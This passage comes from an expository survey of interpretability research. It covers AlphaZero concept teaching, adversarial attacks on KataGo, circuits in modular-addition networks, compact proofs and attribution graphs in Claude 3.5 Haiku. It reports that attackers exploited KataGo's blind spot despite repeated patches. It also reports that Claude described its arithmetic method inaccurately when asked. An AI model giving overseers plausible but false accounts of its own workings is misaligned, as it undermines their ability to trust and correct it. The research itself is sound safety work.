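The novelty filter measures only what people play. A grandmaster may know an idea but avoid it because it is too risky against a human opponent with the clock running. The comparison also uses only AlphaZero's network to represent human games. It can show that a pattern is typical of AlphaZero's play and rare in human play, but grandmasters have to judge whether the idea is new to them.

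### What four grandmasters learned

The four participants were all current or former world champions. Each received three or four concepts that the others did not, with four puzzles per concept in each round. They first tried the puzzles unaided, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. They received no names or descriptions of the concepts. A puzzle counted as solved if the player chose AlphaZero's move.

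| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

All four players improved, and their combined score rose from 25 to 47 per cent. Nearly half of the total gain came from the player who had solved nothing at first. Results rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be rises about once in 18 tries.

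Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would make the gain highly significant. That standard error looks too small, because eight rises, three ties and two falls, all whole numbers and averaging 0.85, have a standard error of at least 0.3. At 0.3 the average gain would still be more than two standard errors above zero, but the evidence is weaker than reported. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

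The lack of a control group is a more serious problem than the arithmetic. No grandmaster studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, although the researchers had made this comparison with the machine pupil. The grandmasters may have learned only that the answers tended to be strange, and looked for stranger moves in the last round. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and reply that top players already search routinely for unobvious moves. That is plausible, but having a few more grandmasters study random puzzles would have provided better evidence. The researchers also divided the puzzles between the rounds at random, so the later ones could have been easier by chance.

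One of the puzzles shows what grasping a concept would involve. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero instead moves the bishop two squares further, provoking a black pawn to advance and attack it, and then retreats to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This seemingly pointless detour weakens the shelter around Black's king, so a few moves later White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which by the usual count means trading nine points for six. White would be losing if the pawn were still on its original square.

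The puzzles in the final round were new, so a player who had only memorised this solution would have gained little from it, and the improvement was not simple imitation. But a player could have picked up a habit, such as preferring slow moves that prepare a sacrifice, without knowing why those moves work. Researchers could test for this by including positions that resemble the puzzles but in which the ordinary move is best. Someone who understood the example above would not give up the queen while the pawn was still on its starting square, and could explain why before seeing any analysis. The study had no puzzles designed to catch a player who applied an idea where it fails.

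Scoring moves can also hide understanding. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, describes grandmasters who mentioned AlphaZero's move but chose a different one, and so received the same score as someone who had never thought of it.

The grandmasters' comments help a little. After seeing the solution to another puzzle for the same concept, one explained that AlphaZero's quiet queen move stops a black knight, protects a pawn and prepares a pawn advance that is "not natural". This is more informative than calling an idea "clever" or "very nice", since people can feel they have understood something when they have not. But it explains only one move, not what the two puzzles have in common, which Schut and colleagues concede is not immediately clear to them either. They linked the concept statistically to labelled ones such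 as *space*, the amount of the board a player controls, which hints at its content.

The study therefore gives some support for teaching, the fifth of the seven tests in section 2, but hardly any for compression. The direction $v$ contains few numbers compared with AlphaZero's network, but no person can decode it, and nobody has put the concept into words that would let another player find the moves. People can answer what-if questions about individual puzzles once AlphaZero has done the calculation.

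The grandmasters had an easier task than Roycroft, since they only had to choose the right plan in a puzzle, not win a long ending against perfect defence. They also had better material, because they saw four positions at a time, linked by a single concept, whereas Roycroft faced tens of millions in no useful order. Grouping examples by concept may itself be a way of explaining without words.

### A blind spot in Go programs

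Roycroft's table was certain to be right, whereas AlphaZero's moves are very good but not guaranteed to be correct. The grandmasters were scored as if those moves were correct, which is reasonable for chess puzzles that Schut and colleagues selected carefully. Assuming that a superhuman program is right is not always safe, as Go shows.

KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, had an excellent record against people and other programs. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes how researchers trained a program solely to beat it. That program won by steering games into a kind of position that KataGo badly misjudged, even when KataGo searched very extensively before each move. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method and used it without a computer to beat several superhuman programs. KataGo's ordinary results had not revealed the weakness because ordinary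 opponents hardly ever created such positions.

KataGo's developer tried to repair the fault by adding such positions to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) found that this made the attack harder and may have narrowed the range of attacks that work, but did not remove the weakness. A newly trained attacker won 65 per cent of its games against a December 2023 version. The developer also added examples from that attacker, but another attacker beat the May 2024 version in 56 per cent of games, even with KataGo searching far more deeply than before. Each repair worked better on the examples used in training than on the general fault. If the developer had understood why KataGo misjudges these positions, they might have known which other examples to include.

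People find the same positions easy to handle. A student who had learned to trust KataGo's judgment everywhere would play them worse than before.

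## Modular addition in small neural networks

KataGo's developer had to repair its blind spot without knowing what in the network caused it. Several teams have studied networks that only add two numbers, which are small enough for researchers to trace much of what happens inside them. Nanda and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they had fully reverse-engineered the procedure such a network learns. Later work has confirmed their central finding but revised much of the rest.

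Addition modulo $p$ works like adding hours on a clock, where $p = 12$. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because 10 + 3 = 13 and 13 − 12 = 1.

### Adding by turning a circle

Nanda and colleagues used $p = 113$. Their network receives two numbers $a$ and $b$ followed by an equals sign, and scores each of the 113 possible answers. It first looks up a list of 128 numbers, called an *embedding*, for each input. Attention then brings the information about $a$ and $b$ together at the equals sign. A layer of 512 neurons processes this information, replacing negative sums with zero. The network learned all its embeddings and weights from 30 per cent of the possible pairs.

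In the procedure that Nanda and colleagues describe, the embedding places every number on a circle. Choose a whole number $k$, called the *frequency*, and let $w = 2\pi k/p$. The number $a$ becomes the point $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$, which we reach by turning through the angle $wa$. To combine two turns, the network uses a pair of identities from school trigonometry:

$$\begin{aligned}\cos w(a+b) &= \cos wa\,\cos wb - \sin wa\,\sin wb\\ \sin w(a+b) &= \sin wa\,\cos wb + \cos wa\,\sin wb\end{aligned}$$

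The last layer compares the result with each possible answer $c$:

$$\cos w(a+b-c) = \cos w(a+b)\,\cos wc + \sin w(a+b)\,\sin wc$$

If $c$ is the right answer, $a+b-c$ is either 0 or $p$. The angle is then zero or a whole number of full turns, so the cosine is 1, the highest value it can have. The network never has to check whether the sum has reached $p$. It runs the procedure at several frequencies at once and adds up the results, so the score for $c$ is roughly

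$$S(c) = \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the strength of frequency $k$.

Take $p = 7$, $a = 5$ and $b = 4$, so that the right answer is $9 - 7 = 2$. With $k = 1$, each step is a seventh of a turn. The number 5 becomes the point (−0.22, −0.97) and 4 becomes (−0.90, −0.43). The first identity gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43), which is −0.22, and the second gives 0.97. The point (−0.22, 0.97) is where the number 2 lies on the circle. The scores for the seven possible answers are as follows:

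| Answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

Frequency 1 alone puts the right answer ahead by 0.38, and adding frequency 2 increases the lead to 1.6. Extra frequencies matter more when $p$ is larger. With 113 possible answers, a single frequency would give a lead of less than 0.002, which small errors could easily wipe out. Nanda and colleagues' network uses five frequencies. If all five had equal strength, the right answer would score 5 and an answer off by one would score about −2.

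### The evidence for the circle

The weights provided the first evidence. Any list of 113 numbers is the sum of a constant and waves of 56 frequencies, and a list without structure needs all of them. The trained embeddings used only six frequencies to any significant extent, and the later layers used five of those: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The weights from the neurons to the scores were almost entirely sines and cosines at the same five frequencies.

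Nanda and colleagues then examined the activations. If the account is right, the last layer should read $\cos w(a+b)$ and $\sin w(a+b)$ from the neurons. The predicted wave explained between 93 and 98 per cent of the variation in each of the ten quantities it reads. Most neurons also worked at a single frequency.

The removal tests mentioned in section 1 confirmed the account. Each of the five frequencies was necessary, and removing everything else from the scores lowered the *loss*, the measure of error that training reduces, by 70 per cent. Nanda and colleagues also replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons with values calculated from a formula, and accuracy did not change.

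Knowing the mechanism let the researchers see it form before it affected test results. The network memorised its training pairs within about 1,400 passes through the data. Over the next 8,000 passes, it gradually built up the circular procedure, but its loss on pairs outside the training set hardly changed. That loss fell suddenly only afterwards, as the network got rid of what it had memorised. However, Barez and colleagues explain that researchers typically derive measures of this kind of progress from the finished network and then apply them to earlier stages, so the measures would have given no warning while the first network of its kind was training.

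The account has also led to successful predictions. Barez and colleagues describe work by Varma and others that treats memorising and generalising as two competing circuits. Varma and others used this idea to predict *ungrokking*, in which a network that has learned to generalise loses that ability, and then observed it.

### The clock and the pizza

The identities above require the network to multiply a quantity that depends on $a$ by one that depends on $b$. Attention can do this, but neurons that only add and set negative totals to zero cannot do it directly. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks whose attention always gave $a$ and $b$ equal weight, and these networks still learned to add modulo 59.

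Zhong and colleagues call the procedure described by Nanda and colleagues the *clock*, and the one they found in the modified networks the *pizza*. Both place the numbers on a circle. A pizza network then takes the point halfway between $a$ and $b$, which is

$$\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

This point lies inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to determine which line the midpoint is on or near. The points nearest to each line form two opposite slices of the pizza. The score for answer $c$ is then

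$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b-c)$$

which is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart $a$ and $b$ are.

Researchers can use that factor to distinguish the two. If $a$ and $b$ are on opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is at the centre, where all the slices meet. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 and 7 have this midpoint, and so do 2 and 8, even though the sums are 8 and 10. A pizza network should have trouble with such pairs, unlike a clock network. With $p = 59$, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some are nearly so.

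To test this, Zhong and colleagues kept only a single circle in the embeddings. The modified network's accuracy dropped to zero for certain distances between $a$ and $b$, while the accuracy of a network with ordinary attention did not depend on the distance. The pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the modified network's scores, and the clock formula about 75 per cent. The modified network's accuracy rose from a third of the pairs with one circle to 91 per cent with three, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. Some networks ran several imperfect pizzas in parallel, and others used arrangements that were not circles.

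These findings suggested that a small change in a network's design could make it learn a different procedure from the same data. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They grouped the neurons by frequency and studied the totals each group receives before it cuts off negative values. These totals should trace a circle in a clock network and fill a disc in a pizza network. They downloaded one network of each type that Zhong and colleagues had trained, and found a disc in both. The two designs also gave nearly the same result across hundreds of newly trained networks. The researchers conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

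They did find a different arrangement in networks that receive the embeddings of $a$ and $b$ side by side instead of added or mixed together. Those networks keep the positions of $a$ and $b$ on two separate circles. The pizza's disc is a flattened version of this arrangement.

This is good evidence about networks that add modulo 59, but Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues did not repeat the analysis for addition modulo 113. In a survey published in November 2026, Barez and colleagues still describe these networks as learning the trigonometric identities.

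### What the neurons contribute

Nobody had yet explained how the neurons produce the waves that the last layer uses. Nanda and colleagues had fitted formulas to the neurons' outputs, and Zhong and colleagues had recorded the outputs for every possible input. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) worked out how the neurons produce these waves in pizza networks.

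Each neuron receives a wave that depends on the midpoint's angle, $w(a+b)/2$, shifted by an amount $\phi$ that differs from neuron to neuron. It cuts off the negative half of the wave. The neuron's effect on the score for $c$ also follows a wave, and Yip and colleagues found that this wave's shift is almost exactly $2\phi$. The shifts are spread fairly evenly round the circle, so adding up the neurons is like estimating the area under a curve with many thin rectangles, one per neuron. Leaving out the factor that depends on the distance between $a$ and $b$, the exact area is

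$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\phi\right)\right]\cos(wc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos w(a+b-c)$$

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The right-hand side is the score the network needs, and no neuron has had to multiply $a$'s contribution by $b$'s. In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the rectangles differ from the exact area by only 3 to 5 per cent. They trained 151 such networks with different random starting points. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency coming in and going out, as the account requires.

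Although this was a pizza network, the clock formula described its scores better than the pizza formula did, explaining 98 per cent of the variation instead of 86. In the same study, Yip and colleagues traced this to a weaker wave in most neurons at twice the main frequency. Doubling the frequency makes opposite points coincide, so the weaker wave helps where the pizza procedure has trouble. Zhong and colleagues had noticed circles at double the frequency but thought they contributed little to the final answers.

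A close match between a network's scores and the clock formula is therefore poor evidence that the network uses the clock algorithm. A network using the pizza algorithm could also have produced the match that Nanda and colleagues found.

### A template based on remainders

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proposes a description general enough to include both the clock and the pizza. It is based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder limits the number to 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second limits it to 10, 23, 36 and so on. The number must be 10, the only one on both lists.

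The theorem cannot split up a prime such as 59 or 113 this way. McCracken and colleagues suggest that the networks use an approximate version. Each frequency gives its highest scores to a group of numbers that are close together on its circle, and the right answer is the number that is in every group. In the example with $p = 7$, frequency 1 gives its highest scores to 1, 2 and 3, and frequency 2 to 2, 5 and 6, so only 2 is in both groups.

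This idea predicts that the number of frequencies should grow very slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of $p$, and it did in networks with and without attention. When the modulus was 66, the networks tended to learn frequencies that divide it exactly, which is where the original theorem applies. But networks often learned only one frequency that fits the theorem, along with several that do not, although McCracken and colleagues had expected them to follow it whenever the modulus can be factorised. The logarithmic growth does not hold for networks with a single layer of neurons and no trainable embeddings, which use every available frequency. McCracken and colleagues do not know why adding embeddings or more layers changes this.

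The accounts mostly describe different parts of the procedure, or the same part in more or less detail:

| Account | What it describes | Relation to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers on circles, scores as sums of cosines | The embeddings and the final scores | Shared by the clock and the pizza |
| Clock | How the network combines $a$ and $b$ | Rival of the pizza |
| Pizza | How the network combines $a$ and $b$ | Rival of the clock |
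| Numerical integration | How the neurons turn the midpoint into scores | Fills in a step of the pizza |
| Approximate remainders | How several frequencies single out one answer | Compatible with either the clock or the pizza |

The circle is the best-established part of the explanation. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven studies that found it and calls it a robust regularity. An overseer could rely on it while researchers still disagree about whether any of these networks uses the clock algorithm.

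### A dispute over shuffles

Addition modulo $p$ forms a *group*, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. The 120 ways to shuffle five cards also form a group, but their order matters, since shuffle A followed by B usually gives a different result from B followed by A. Researchers have trained small networks to take any two shuffles and name the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one and then the other.

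Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, argued that these networks represent each shuffle as a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the two shuffles. To score a possible answer, the network multiplies the combined matrix by the matrix that undoes that answer and takes the trace of the result, which is largest when the two cancel out. For modular addition the matrices are rotations and the trace is $2\cos w(a+b-c)$, so the procedure that Nanda and colleagues found is a special case. In the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied, two types of matrix accounted for about 85 per cent of the variation in the scores, and removing the other 15 per cent did not harm performance.

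Dashiell Stander and colleagues explained the same kind of network differently in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023). On their account, each neuron sorts shuffles into classes called *cosets*. One neuron might detect whether the combined shuffle moves the second card to the fourth place. If it does, the neuron barely activates. Otherwise, it raises the scores of shuffles that put another card there. Many such neurons combined rule out every answer but one.

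Ayonrinde and Jaburi had these two explanations in mind when they wrote about plausible accounts that contradict each other. Both teams had supported their explanations by changing parts of the network, but this evidence did not settle the matter. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated Stander's interventions on a network that they knew could not work by cosets, and the results pointed in the same direction as before. The result of an intervention can refute an explanation, but a result that supports one explanation may also fit others.

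### Compact proofs

A stricter test is to use the explanation to prove how accurate the network is. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) write a program that computes a percentage from the network's weights, and prove that the network's true accuracy is at least that high. The simplest such program tries every possible input, and a *compact proof* takes fewer calculations.

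An explanation can shorten the proof by showing which inputs the network treats alike. If the network handles a thousand inputs in the same way, the program may need to check only one of them. No explanation matches a trained network exactly, so the program has to assume that whatever the explanation leaves out does as much damage as possible. A more accurate explanation leaves out less, which makes the guarantee higher. A false explanation can make the guarantee too low to be useful, but it can't make the guarantee false, because the program checks the explanation against the actual weights.

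Gross and colleagues tried this on small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are almost 17 million possible inputs. The network pays about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the number one below it, and then copies whatever it attends to most. The team designed 102 versions of the proof, which use this explanation to different degrees, and ran them on 151 networks. These are four of them, with average results:

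| What the proof uses | Calculations | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: it tries every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| The network's division into separate paths, and the fact that the order of the numbers hardly matters | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Also the fact that attention increases with the size of the number | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder estimate of the errors | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

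The first shortcut makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The next makes it only 16 times shorter but lowers the guarantee by 25 points. The last two rows differ because the better estimate separates a quantity's average from its deviations. This helps when the quantity barely varies, which is true of some of the quantities according to the explanation. Gross and colleagues also found that, for proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks that matched the explanation more closely.

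Guarantees become weak when small unexplained errors pass through several steps. The network's attention depends on several matrices multiplied together. Gross and colleagues could simplify the whole product with little error. Simplifying each matrix separately would take less computation, but the program must then allow for the errors combining in the worst possible way, and that worst case is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. In practice the errors mostly don't reinforce one another, but Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why.

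Yip and colleagues had the same difficulty with the adding networks. Their rectangles were off by 3 to 5 per cent, but without trying every input they could only prove that the error was below about 50 to 70 per cent. Rectangles that overlap in one place partly make up for gaps nearby, and the team found no quick way to prove how much this reduces the error.

### How the proofs bore on the dispute

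Wu and colleagues found structure in the shuffling networks that both earlier teams had missed. The matrices move the arrows in a small set onto one another. For networks that shuffle four cards, the arrows can point to the corners of a tetrahedron, and each shuffle rearranges the corners. For five cards, a typical set has five evenly spaced arrows in four-dimensional space, and the network has at least one neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of arrows.

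A neuron's weights fit this description if and only if they fit the descriptions of both Chughtai and Stander. Both teams were therefore right about individual neurons but didn't explain how the neurons work together. The new account also explains why Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned one type of matrix much more often than another of the same size, a result that had puzzled them. The common type needs at least 25 neurons, and the rare one needs 100.

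Wu and colleagues then trained 100 networks on shuffles of five cards and turned the explanations into proofs. Trying all 14,400 pairs took 2.2 seconds on average and showed that the networks were essentially perfect. The proof based on cosets gave a lower bound of 0 per cent on accuracy for every network. The proof based on arrows took 0.75 seconds and gave a bound close to 100 per cent for about half of the networks and 0 per cent for most of the others. Wu and colleagues found that many of the networks where it failed lacked some of the structure in the arrow-based explanation. For example, some had no neurons for certain pairs of arrows.

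A guarantee of zero shows that the coset account, at least as Wu and colleagues formalised it, leaves open too many ways for the network to fail. It does not refute the account, because turning an explanation into a proof involves choices, and Wu and colleagues admit that theirs may have been too pessimistic. Their proofs were also a stricter test of their own explanation than the earlier tests had been. All 100 networks had the features that Chughtai and Stander reported, yet Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of the networks.

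These proofs all concern single-layer networks with so few possible inputs that a computer can try every one. Trying them all already shows how accurate a network is, so the main use of the proofs so far has been to grade explanations. Gross and colleagues left larger models and more complex tasks to future work. In 2025, McCracken and colleagues studied networks with up to four layers. They supported their account with theorems about idealised neurons and close fits to trained ones, but did not prove a guarantee for any particular network. Language models that add numbers are harder still, because addition is only one of many things they do.

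The adding network passes the verification test in section 2, because anyone can try all the pairs. It also does well on the compression test, since a reader who knows some trigonometry can reconstruct the procedure from a list of frequencies and a few identities. Researchers can answer what-if questions about removing a circle, and can predict which pairs a pizza network will get wrong if only one circle is left. The teaching test hardly applies, because this method wouldn't make addition easier for anyone.

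Rebuilding a network is a weaker test of understanding than it seems, because a person can build a working equivalent and still be wrong about how the original works. In 2023 Andrey Gromov used formulas to write down the weights of a similar network that adds correctly. Yip and colleagues point out that he gave too little evidence that trained networks follow those formulas.

The last test is whether people know where an explanation stops holding. The shuffling networks are the better example here, because the proofs showed Wu and colleagues which networks they could not yet vouch for, before anyone had worked out what was different about those networks.

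## Explaining the mechanisms of large language models

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic released in October 2024, adds 36 and 59 without using the method children learn at school. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced the calculation through the model and found two parallel paths. They describe each path as a series of *features*, patterns of activity that each respond to one thing, such as a number ending in 6.

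One path estimates the size of the answer. It combines "something near 36" with "something near 60" and gets a sum near 92. The other path uses only the last digits. A feature that responds to a 6 and a 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Of the numbers that end in 5, only 95 is close to 92. The model never has to carry a 1, because the estimate can be off by almost five and still pick out the right answer.

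Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got 95. It answered that it had added the ones, "carried the 1" and added the tens. They traced this 95 too and found the same two paths. They explain that the model learned to describe arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to do arithmetic by being adjusted until its answers were right. Nothing in training forced the description to match the method. An overseer who asked the model for its method would have received a plausible but wrong answer.

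The same features are also active in text that contains no explicit addition. In a list of references, the model had to supply the year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year is the volume number plus 1959, so the answer is 1995, and the feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was active. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model's answer changed to 1998.

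### How to draw an attribution graph

The tracing method is the subject of a companion paper by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), *Circuit Tracing*. To get features that are easier to label than single neurons, the researchers first train a substitute for the model's MLP parts. The substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at any one *token* (a word or part of a word). If $h^\ell$ is the running list of numbers at layer $\ell$, the features' activations and the substitute's imitation of the MLP output are

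$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^\ell h^\ell), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell} a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. In the second formula, a feature can contribute to its own layer and all later ones, which shortens the chains of features that people have to follow. Training pushes the substitute to match the MLP outputs and penalises it for using many features at once.

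On a smaller model with 18 layers, the substitute's most likely next token matched the original's in only about half of the cases tested. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add *error nodes*, which supply whatever the features fail to reproduce, and copy the original model's attention. The corrected substitute gives exactly the original output on that prompt, though it may use different mechanisms to produce it.

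With attention held fixed, the influence of one feature on another is a simple product. If feature $s$ has activation $a_s$ and its connection to feature $t$ has weight $w_{s\to t}$, the arrow from $s$ to $t$ has strength

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

and the arrows arriving at $t$ add up to its total input. The resulting *attribution graph* can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt. A program removes the least influential parts, typically cutting the number of nodes by a factor of ten while losing about a fifth of the explained behaviour. The researchers then label the remaining features by looking at texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand. The neat diagram with two paths appears only after these steps.

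The method can also explain why the model needs a feature for the pair 6 and 9 instead of computing their sum directly. A feature becomes active when the contributions of its inputs add up to more than a threshold. Suppose a single feature responded to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The four contributions would then total more than twice the threshold. The same four contributions also make up 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so at least one of those sums would exceed the threshold too, although neither equals 5. The model therefore cannot build a feature for "the sum is 5" in one step, and features for particular pairs of digits provide the intermediate step.

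### What the graph leaves out and how interventions test it

Because the researchers copy the model's attention, a graph can show what information moved from one token to another but not why. This matters little when the model adds 36 and 59. But when Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed only that the model chose B because it had marked B as correct. It did not show the step where the model recognised 1945 as the right year.

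Error nodes can hide just as much of the mechanism. When a request for malware was written in scrambled capital letters, nearly every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so nobody could trace why the model refused. Graphs also normally omit inactive features, even when the model gave its answer because something switched a feature off.

A graph is therefore a hypothesis, and the researchers test it by changing features in the original model. In the addition example, they reversed the sign of a group of features and observed how the others changed. Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" disrupted the last-digit path but left the estimate mostly intact. The model answered 98, as expected if it had kept the estimate and added 9 to 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should have produced 92, but the model answered 91. Suppressing the approximate features disrupted the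 estimate but not the last digit. These results are good evidence for two separable paths, but the finer predictions are less reliable.

These tests are also coarser than the graphs. Lindsey and colleagues usually change whole groups of features, keep attention fixed, and choose the range of layers where the effect is largest. The way they make the change guarantees some of the agreement, so they give most weight to effects on the model's final output. Across many pairs of features, the influence in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the earlier feature. The graph's predictions were much worse for effects many layers later.

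Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even those capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Trout also warned against relying on this kind of satisfaction as evidence. Ameisen and colleagues report misreading one of their own features. Based on ordinary text, they thought the feature for a 6 and a 9 was a feature for sums ending in 5. They noticed the mistake because they could plot the feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Nobody can plot every relevant case for a feature that seems to concern deception or refusal.

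Researchers from Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other organisations have since joined Anthropic in replicating and extending the method, as the interpretability website Neuronpedia reports.

### Helices and heuristics

Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues explained arithmetic in language models differently. They studied individual neurons and concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics". Each neuron responds to some pattern in the problem, such as a sum within a certain range, and raises the scores of the answers that fit. No single neuron computes the sum, but enough of them together single out one number.

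Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found that language models represent numbers as points on a *helix*, a shape like a coiled spring. Position along the spring gives the number's size, and position around the coils gives its remainder, for example after division by 10 or 100. When they kept only this part of the representation, the models could still do much of the arithmetic. They proposed that the models add by rotating the helix, much like the clock procedure that small networks use in the previous section.

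The two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku partly match both accounts. Ameisen and colleagues found many of the heuristics that Nikankin's team had described, and also graphed the connections between them. The last-digit path resembles the coils of the helix, and the estimate resembles its length. But some important features respond to sums that begin with a particular digit, such as those from 90 to 99, and waves do not describe these well. The helix may be a good account of how models store numbers but a less complete account of how they add them.

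The studies looked at different models and different parts, so they might all be right. Which mechanism a model uses could still matter to an overseer. A model that relies on heuristics might fail on an isolated group of sums where the heuristics conflict, while a fault in a coil would affect sums in a regular pattern.

### Too many explanations for one network

All these accounts rely on tests by intervention, and some researchers doubt that passing such tests is enough. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network so small that they could list every candidate explanation of it. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

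Several combinations of simpler logical steps produce XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks whether the first is 1 without the second, or the second without the first. Méloux and colleagues asked which of these the network used and where.

They first looked for circuits that still gave perfect answers with the rest of the network removed, and found 85. For each circuit, they then listed the ways of reading its neurons as logical steps that fit its activations. They found 535.8 such readings per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total.

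They then worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for places where the network might carry it out. They tested each candidate with *interchange interventions*. Suppose a neuron is supposed to record whether both inputs are 1. We run the network on the inputs 1 and 1, save the neuron's activation, and insert it while the network processes 1 and 0. If the explanation is right, the output should change from 1 to 0, because the rest of the algorithm now uses the activation that stands for both inputs being 1. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms and found 159 placements that passed every such test, including some for each algorithm.

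As the width of the hidden layers increased from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks, but did not solve the problem of multiple interpretations. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

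Méloux and colleagues discuss one possible reply, that an explanation need not be unique if it predicts behaviour and lets people control it. Physicists can describe the same moving body with two sets of equations that use different quantities but always predict the same motion. The reply is reasonable as long as the rival explanations agree about everything an overseer will use them for. But two explanations of the XOR network may predict the same output for every input while pointing to different neurons, and a repair based on the wrong one could fail.

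Another reply is to set a higher standard for explanations. The circuit test shows only whether part of the network *can* do the job alone, not whether the whole network relies on that part. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should also account for the parts it leaves out. They doubt that choosing the simplest candidate would be enough, since that would mean rejecting a quite different explanation because it has one extra node.

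Nobody knows how much of this carries over to language models, where researchers cannot list all the candidate explanations. Large models do many tasks at once, which might rule out some candidates, but they also have far more parts. Attribution graphs have usually passed a few interventions each, which is less testing than the 159 placements all passed.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

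The second challenge is connecting an algorithm to a network. This requires a *mapping* that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's intermediate values. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) give an example of a simple mapping in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. Two neurons receive $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_2 - x_1$, and each replaces negative values with zero. If the inputs are equal, both activations are zero; otherwise, one is positive and the other is zero. The mapping can therefore recover the algorithm's step "are the inputs the same?" just by checking whether the two activations are equal.

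A mapping can also be so powerful that it performs the algorithm's computation itself. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, researchers who allow any mapping can match any algorithm to any network. One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations. A sufficiently complicated mapping can then recover the input from the activations, compute the value the algorithm would have at that point, and treat the activations as a code for that value. Another assumption ensures that some activation exists for each output an intervention requires.

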